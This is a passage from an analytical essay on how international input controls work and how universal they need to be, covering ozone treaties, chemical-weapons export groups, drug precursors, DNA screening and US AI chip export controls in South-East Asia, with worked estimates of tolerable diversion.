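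Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, attributes the protocol's success to the trade ban, which made joining the better choice once enough countries were in, and to the clause, which let the early members commit themselves together. He is less hopeful about copying the protocol. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. Restrictions also reduce members' own trade, and blocking nearly everything made with fossil fuels would cost them far more than a ban on CFCs and a few products.

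### Money for poorer members, and cheap substitutes

China and India, which had large home markets for refrigerators, did not join the Montreal Protocol at the start. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, though by then both countries also faced the protocol's ban on trade with non-members.

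A fund and a trade ban work better together. In the example, the seventh country is only $1.5 million short of wanting to join, so a payment slightly above that would bring it in, and the others would then join without payment. Without the ban, a fund would have to offer the last outsider more than $44 million.

A rival explanation for the protocol's success is that giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and it had substitutes to sell. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, some of which saved money. If a substitute cut the profit in the example to $100,000 a tonne, the first country to join would break even without a trade ban or fund.

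The substitutes probably explain why rich countries moved so fast, but they explain less about the rest. A developing country with new CFC factories still had to write them off, and the fund existed to pay for that. The treaty also helped create the substitutes, because companies had little reason to invest in them until they knew governments would restrict CFCs. Nearly every country faced the ban and the falling cost of substitutes at about the same time, so the membership record does not show how much each one mattered.

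The Montreal Protocol had 170 members by 2000, according to DeSombre (2000). In the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre calls that experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular", which suggests that it may not carry over to other input controls. Refrigerator makers could accept a different chemical as long as it cooled, but drug makers will accept only one that still produces the drug.

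Universal membership did not end the cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China, although China had been a member for over two decades. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect the violation because the gas collects in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it, but this method can't find a diverted server or a drum of precursor.

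### The Australia Group

When only a few countries can make an input, most other countries have no sales to gain by staying out of the regime, and their membership matters much less. The suppliers can coordinate controls among themselves.

Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s led to one such regime, the Australia Group. UN inspectors later identified 207 companies from 21 states that had helped build up Iraq's chemical weapons capability, according to Abe (2015), in *Contemporary Challenge of Chemical Non-Proliferation and International Law*. Many of the goods were ordinary industrial chemicals and equipment that exporters could sell without a licence. In 1985 Australia invited other supplier countries to agree on which exports to control, and the group has met regularly since. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union.

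The Australia Group has no treaty, and each government issues its own licences. Members keep common lists of chemicals, biological materials and equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules don't cover the equipment, such as reactors and valves. If one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer refused in Germany to place the order in Japan.

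A suppliers' group like the Australia Group can act quickly and does not have to pay or threaten anyone, but it works only while its members dominate supply. India joined in 2018. China and Russia have large chemical industries and belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they are not members of the group. Some developing countries have also complained that the group restricts trade with countries that have already given up chemical weapons by treaty. The American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking machines also depend on dominating supply. They are likely to hold better for now, because far fewer companies can build those machines than can make chemicals.

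### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can bind states that have not joined a control regime. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control related materials, including their export and transit. The Council acted a few months after the exposure of a network, run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, that had sold nuclear technology and ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia.

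Governments had six months to report what they had done. About 130 had reported after two years, and 176 by the end of 2016, leaving 17 that had never reported. These reports, like the OPCW's figures, are only governments' own accounts of their laws. The resolution sets no penalty for doing nothing, so in the example it would not change any figure in the table.

The effect of Security Council Resolution 1540 has been slow and indirect. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, partly to meet the resolution. Thailand's first export permits for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses) began on 30 July 2026, 22 years after the resolution, according to The Nation's *Thailand to tighten dual-use export rules to block WMD-related misuse*. The Thai trade department said the permits fulfilled obligations under Security Council resolutions. The first phase covers only nuclear-related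 goods, so it does not apply to AI chips.

### Malaysia's permits and missing records

In July 2025 the United States was drafting a licence requirement for AI chips bound for Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced its own permit requirement. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) says the permit covers all exports and transit of such chips, and reminds companies of the risk of "secondary sanctions on their businesses".

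The legal duty is narrower than the announcement because the ministry used a clause of the 2010 act that Malaysia wrote with weapons of mass destruction in mind. Exporters must notify the ministry 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips will support such weapons, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A dealer in Penang who resells servers to a Shanghai company for a video app might therefore have no duty to notify anyone. If a case reaches the ministry, the applicant must attach a re-export licence from the country of origin, which in effect lets the US government decide.

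The permits also covered chips leaving Malaysia, while the government had no record of those arriving. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that in November 2026 Malaysia required no licence to import AI chips and did not make data centres name their users. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Industry sources estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market.

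Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was a test of these powers. Johari said on 12 November that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Eleven days later Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Within days, the listing forced Malaysia's investment agency to tell data centres not to host or serve these companies, a restriction Malaysian law had not imposed.

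The government now plans to make data centres declare their electricity use and how many chips under US controls they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* says the ministry has begun to collect customer information, and the data centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027. Operators that rent out only space, power and cooling may have little to declare about users, because they may not know who uses the computers inside.

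Malaysia has a lot to lose whether or not it enforces American chip controls. Data centres made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and some of that depends on Chinese customers. All of the most advanced projects depend on American chips. Amir Hamzah Azizan, Malaysia's second finance minister, told Bloomberg, "We will comply." A permit that applied to few sales may have looked like a good compromise in 2025, since it addressed American complaints without driving Chinese customers away. The US introduced its licence requirement for Malaysia 16 months later.

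### Singapore's fraud cases and Thailand's checks

Singapore refuses to enforce American export law but prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. Its fraud case against three men, opened in early 2025, has since grown. According to Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), officers of three related companies falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the three would be the end user of the servers. The police have frozen more than S$56 million in assets, nearly all of it the value of a single house. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that in November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, whose two companies had bought 917 of the servers for over US$100 million. The accusations are still before the courts.

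A fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, so it could deter dealers who sign false end-use certificates. It also lets Singapore act without taking sides between Washington and Beijing. But the charge requires a false statement, so if a dealer told the truth to a willing supplier, or never promised anything about resale, Singapore could prosecute only if the dealer had broken some other Singaporean law.

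Thailand has relied mostly on administrative pressure. In May 2026, after reports linked Thai companies to diversion, its investment board began working with customs to check electronics shipments more closely. The Nation's *Thailand Crackdown* reports that the board also stopped giving tax breaks to businesses that import parts and send them on after simple assembly. This removes a reward for transshipment, though smugglers who can sell a server for double its price have little need for a tax break. In November a Thai vice-minister promised action against data centres that re-export chips.

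American pressure got the attention of all three governments, but the United States may not keep rewarding good conduct. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had stopped deliveries to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new licences. Singapore had been prosecuting dealers for more than a year and a half by then, but its customers faced the same pause. Unless countries that enforce the controls soon get licences more easily, governments will have less reason to enforce them.

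### Members on paper, and help with enforcement

A government is most likely to join without complying when signing is enough to lift the penalty and outsiders cannot easily check its conduct. Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, immediately lifted the treaty's trade ban on it. Abe shows that promises may be unreliable without verification. In the years before the convention, dozens of states announced that they had no chemical weapons, but India, Libya and South Korea turned out to have kept some. The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-members that met its limits is a better model, because the reward depended on data about their conduct.

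Some governments would enforce more if they could. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University argues in Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* that several South-East Asian regulators lack capacity more than political will, since they don't have the expertise to trace a company through layers of offshore owners. Malaysia only partly fits this description, because in 2025 the ministry could have required importers of a few expensive machines to register, which would not have taken much expertise.

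The best evidence that aid works comes from the ozone fund, which pays for specialist government offices in developing countries as well as new equipment. Those countries largely met their CFC deadlines, though the substitutes also helped. The evidence for aid with export controls is much weaker. The United States has trained foreign customs and licensing officers for decades, but the number trained does not show whether fewer goods were diverted. The Security Council's committee for Resolution 1540 can match a government that needs help with a donor, but it has no project budget of its own.

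For AI chips, the most useful help might be sales records. Prime Minister Wong said on 24 November that Singapore had asked the United States for information about Megaspeed and that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The two governments are working out how American officials could enforce the controls there themselves. In Malaysia, Johari has asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips so that customs officers can check whether the machines are still in the country, The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports.

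## How close to universal a regime must be

Bringing in the last few governments can take decades and cost a lot of money, so it matters whether a regime needs them. That depends mainly on how much of the input it takes to do harm. Every tonne of carbon does some harm, training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, and one order of DNA may be enough to make a weapon.

### Harm that adds up

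In the simulation by Clausing and colleagues, the EU and the UK use only about a tenth of the world's steel and aluminium, yet their carbon price lowers world emissions by 79 million tonnes after leakage. The reduction would grow if more countries joined, but the policy doesn't need a minimum membership to start working.

A regime that covers some countries helps only if producers outside it cannot replace all the supply it cuts. When American states restricted cold medicines, Mexican methamphetamine producers replaced nearly all of the lost supply. So for this kind of harm, a government should care more about whether the countries that could expand production fastest have joined than about how many have joined.

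### Harm that takes a large quantity

When the barred user needs a lot of the input, a regime can let some of it through and still work. It holds as long as outside supply and diversion together stay below the quantity needed. The largest share of lawful trade that can go astray is therefore:

Tolerable diversion = (quantity needed − outside supply) / lawful trade

Outside supply is what the user can get from producers the control does not bind, including its own factories. Lawful trade is what companies in participating states sell over the same period. Suppose a country needs 100,000 chips to train a leading AI model, outsiders supply none, and companies lawfully sell 5 million each year. The limit is 100,000 out of 5 million, or 2 per cent. The table shows the limit for other invented figures.

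| Chips needed | Outside supply | Lawful trade | Tolerable diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 5 million | 2% |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 5 million | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10 million | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 5 million | None |

The regime fails if outsiders can supply the whole quantity, even if nobody in the participating states breaks the rules. The limit also tightens as an input becomes more popular, because the same 100,000 chips are harder to notice in a larger trade.

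The formula assumes that one user can collect all the diverted goods, but several companies may compete for them, and none may get enough. It also assumes that the user has one year to collect them. Chips, unlike precursors, last for years, so a buyer who can wait four years needs only 0.5 per cent of the trade each year.

### The condition applied to chips

Published estimates of how many chips must be smuggled to be useful are surprisingly low. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a study by the think tank IAPS from when the A100 and H100 were Nvidia's newest chips, put the threshold at 25,000 chips a year from the latest two generations, about as many A100s as OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. IAPS called the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but expected that many chips a year to sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for about five years.

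Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. If China had no other supply, holding it to 25,000 chips would have meant limiting diversion to about 0.6 per cent of those sales. Epoch AI's smuggling study gives a median estimate of 280,000 chips diverted to China that year, or 6 per cent of Nvidia's sales, and a low estimate of 110,000, or 2.4 per cent. The controls therefore missed this target by a wide margin, and Huawei's own 800,000 chips would have put China over 25,000 even without smuggling.

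The controls would not have worked if the chips had been split among many buyers either. CNAS (2025) found that Chinese sellers who stated their stock offered an average of around 1,200 chips per server listing, though it considers these data patchy. A buyer could reach 25,000 chips with only about 21 listings of that size. Epoch AI counts roughly 80,000 chips in the alleged Super Micro scheme alone.

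The answer is different if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from keeping pace with American ones. Suppose they would need 5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a round figure chosen for illustration. Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million, so the limit on diversion is (5 million − 880,000) / 23 million, or about 18 per cent of Nvidia's output. If smugglers again diverted 6 per cent, China would get about 1.4 million H100-equivalents from them and 2.3 million in all, less than half of what it needed.

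Several other sources would narrow this margin:

- Huawei is not the only Chinese producer. In ChinaTalk's count, other companies made more than a fifth of China's domestic computing power. Including them at the same ratio would lower the limit to about 17 per cent.
- Chips that Washington licenses for China have the same effect as outside supply. A million H200s would lower the limit to about 14 per cent.
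- Renting is the largest of the four sources that ChinaTalk counts, with a median of 1.03 million H100-equivalents against 904,000 from Chinese-made chips, 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggling. It is also the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because the data centres are too far away. But the engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives evidently thought the distance manageable. Even adding all the rented chips to the 2.3 million gives only about 3.3 million, well short of 5 million.

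The quantity of chips needed to keep pace also rises every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a leading company's needs grow as fast, a stock of chips that is enough today will cover 40 per cent of them in a year and 16 per cent in two. Huawei's output would have to grow faster than that to catch up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI found that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it got from all its Chinese suppliers, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

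Huawei's largest known projects show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

If the goal is to keep a country from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, the tolerable diversion shrinks as training methods improve. If a model that can plan a serious cyberattack needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number next year, the tolerable diversion halves too. Controls could then keep China behind the leading American companies without keeping it from building such a model.

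### The condition applied to fentanyl precursors

Americans use very little fentanyl by weight. Kilmer, Pardo and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Illegally Manufactured Fentanyl Could the U.S. Be Consuming?*, tried to find an upper limit because they thought an accurate estimate was impossible. They assumed first that fentanyl had replaced heroin in every illegal opioid market, then that everyone with an opioid use disorder used only fentanyl. Both calculations suggest that Americans probably used less than ten tons of pure fentanyl in 2021. The best recent estimates for cocaine and heroin are 145 and 47 tons.

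Mishra reported that the three-ton precursor shipment that a notice stopped in 2025 was enough for up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. If Americans use nine tons of fentanyl a year, that shipment could have supplied between a sixth and a third of the annual market, and supplying all of it would take roughly 8 to 19 tons of the same chemical.

INCB's notice system monitored 32,000 tons of controlled precursors in 2024, plus 5 billion litres of liquids. If all 32,000 tons were suitable for making fentanyl, diverting 0.03 to 0.06 per cent would be enough. The actual share must be higher, because the total covers every controlled precursor and fentanyl precursors are probably a small part of it. If lawful trade in the one chemical came to 200 tons a year (an invented figure), the share would be between 4 and 10 per cent.

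Both calculations assume no outside supply, which is unrealistic because laboratories can switch to unlisted chemicals. If Mexican producers could get 20 tons of unlisted substitutes a year, they could make as much fentanyl as before even if no company diverted any of the listed chemicals.

Even a partial shortage of chemicals reduces the harm from fentanyl, because that harm grows with the amount produced. A lab that gets two thirds of the chemicals it wants makes less of the drug, whereas a company with two thirds of the chips for a training run may have to train a smaller model or wait. If there really was a fentanyl shortage in 2023, producers were probably still getting much of what they needed.

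### Harm that takes one purchase

A person who wants one dangerous piece of DNA can keep trying after a refusal, so average coverage says little unless refusals have consequences. Suppose a share p of companies would fill the order, the buyer picks companies at random, and each refusal has a chance q of getting the buyer caught before the next attempt. On every attempt the buyer succeeds, is caught, or goes on to another company. The chance of succeeding in the end is:

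Eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If 14 per cent of companies would fill the order and nobody reports refusals, the buyer eventually succeeds. If each refusal carries a 20 per cent risk of being caught, the buyer's chance of success falls to 45 per cent. At a 50 per cent risk, it falls to 25 per cent.

To cut a buyer's chance of success to 5 per cent, no more than about 1 per cent of providers could be careless if each refused order carries a 20 per cent risk of being caught, or about 2.6 per cent if the risk is 50 per cent. Among 700 providers, that is at most 7 careless companies at the lower risk and about 18 at the higher. Reporting refused orders can therefore make up for some missing coverage, but not against a buyer who already knows which company is careless.

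Zakaria and colleagues treat screening as one of several imperfect safeguards, which is a reasonable way to think about this case. If a buyer has a 45 per cent chance of getting the DNA and a 10 per cent chance of being able to use it, the overall risk is 4.5 per cent. That is still high for an event that could start an epidemic, but it is a tenth of the risk from an expert who could certainly use the DNA.

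No matter how many other states join a trade control, it does nothing against a government that can make a nerve agent in its own laboratory, as in the poisonings blamed on Russia.

### The cases compared

The table puts the cases side by side. Outsiders' speed means how quickly other suppliers could replace what the control removed.

| Case | Coverage on paper | Effective participation | Outsiders' speed | Quantity needed | Result and how long it lasted |
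|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in the EU and UK (simulated for metals) | About 10% of world use | High | Years | No minimum | 85% of the cut survives while the price stays |
| Heroin chemicals, US law of 1989 | United States | High | Slow | Tons | Scarcer heroin for 2 to 5 years |
| Methamphetamine, closure of two suppliers, 1995 | Over half of US precursor supply | High | Months | Tons | Price recovered in 4 months, use in about 18 |
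| Cocaine chemical, US rule of 2006 | United States | High | Slow | Tons | Less use for at least 7 years |
| Methamphetamine, Mexican company closed in 2007 | Mexico | High for that company | About a year | Tons | Treatment admissions down 56% until 2008 |
| Finished fentanyl, China's 2019 control | Main source of the purest drug | High | Fast, from Mexico | A few tons | Direct route still closed, but supply continued |
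| Fentanyl precursors | 191 states | Uneven | Disputed | About 8 to 19 tons a year for the US | Possible shortage from 2023 |
| AI chips since 2022 | Nearly all of the best chips | Strong at factories, weak among resellers | Slow | 25,000 for one lab, millions to keep pace | Diversion continues, but a wide gap remains after 4 years |
| Synthetic DNA | Over half of sales, by industry's account | About 1 in 10 companies visibly screens | Immediate | One order | No confirmed attack, so no measure |
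| Chemical weapons | 193 states | 130 report full basic laws | States can make their own | Small | Attacks continued, most blamed on members |

Several of these judgements are rough. The heroin and cocaine rows come from the same small group of researchers. Nobody has measured outsiders' speed directly, so the speeds in the table are inferred from how long each effect lasted.

### Does anything short of universal fail?

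The heroin case is good evidence that a control can work even if it leaves gaps that supply could move through. When the United States restricted acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, it acted alone, and most of its heroin came from Mexico and South-East Asia. Giommoni and colleagues report that the American price rose by 93 per cent and purity fell by 40 per cent. The original study suggests that the law affected production in those regions, presumably because makers there had relied on American chemicals.

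The 2006 cocaine rule worked for longer still. American production and exports of sodium permanganate had surged in the years before it, probably because cocaine makers were using it in place of a chemical the United States already restricted. After the rule, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent. Other countries could have supplied the chemical, but if they did, it took them a long time.

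A regime that is far from universal can still be effective for years. The effects of methamphetamine controls have usually been short-lived, but after the American wholesale rules of 1997, treatment admissions in California fell by 31 per cent and stayed down for four years. The rules had no effect in Texas. The chip controls have kept Chinese companies well behind in computing power for four years, despite hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

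Near-universal membership can also work well. According to the South African broadcaster Channel Africa, INCB says its system of estimates and reports has kept diversion of legally produced narcotic drugs "very low" and that diversion of psychotropic substances has "virtually stopped". INCB is judging its own system, however, and part of the success may have come from criminals shifting to illegal laboratories, since they have less reason to steal medicines when they can make synthetic drugs themselves.

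### Is partial coverage enough?

Controls adopted only by a group of willing countries are also clearly not enough. The company closures of 1995 and 2007 each cut methamphetamine use sharply, but both times traffickers found other suppliers within about 18 months.

Canada's rules of 2003 and 2004, which did not bind Mexican producers, seem to have had no benefit. Hospital admissions for methamphetamine in Canada rose by about 20 per cent after each of the rules' last two phases. China's 2019 control of finished fentanyl likewise left Mexican laboratories free to expand.

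The success of a control depends on more than its coverage. One country acting alone made heroin scarcer for years, while a closure that removed most of a market's known supply worked for only months. The more successful controls removed something that producers could not quickly buy elsewhere or replace with another chemical. Chinese AI developers are in a similar position for now, because the only chips they can switch to are weaker and in short supply.

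The pattern rests on few cases, and they differed in other ways. Between 1989 and 2007, the American market changed and Mexican trafficking organisations grew. It would be risky to predict from ten cases how long a new control will last, but they do suggest first asking how soon another supplier could fill the gap.

### If the aim is delay or cost

A regime that cannot prevent something may still delay it. If a country needs 100,000 chips and diverts 0.5 per cent of a lawful trade of 5 million a year, it gets 25,000 a year and takes four years to reach its target. At 2 per cent it takes one year, and at 4 per cent six months. Halving diversion doubles the delay, so better enforcement is useful even when it falls far short of the level needed for prevention.

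If lawful sales grow 2.5-fold each year and the diverted share stays at 0.5 per cent, the country reaches 100,000 chips in a little over two years instead of four. But if the number of chips it needs also grows 2.5-fold each year, it never collects more than about a sixth of that number. After one year it has 25,000 chips and needs 250,000, and after two it has 87,500 and needs 625,000.

Controls that only briefly delay a country in reaching a specific capability can therefore still keep it behind the leading countries indefinitely, so it matters a great deal which of these Washington wants to do to China.

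The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. With drugs, even a few months help, because preventing an overdose death in 1995 was a gain whatever happened to the price afterwards. With AI chips, a delay is valuable mainly if governments and companies use the time, for example to improve their defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, since otherwise they face the same danger a few years later.

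Raising costs deters only buyers who care about the price. Smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times their original price, so 100,000 B300s would cost $6 billion to $8 billion instead of about $4 billion. That could deter a start-up, but probably not a large company backed by the Chinese government. Fentanyl producers need so little precursor that they would hardly notice a higher price.

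For a weapon, the useful measure of delay is the number of attempts to buy its inputs, because each refused order gives police another chance to notice the buyer, if someone reads the reports.
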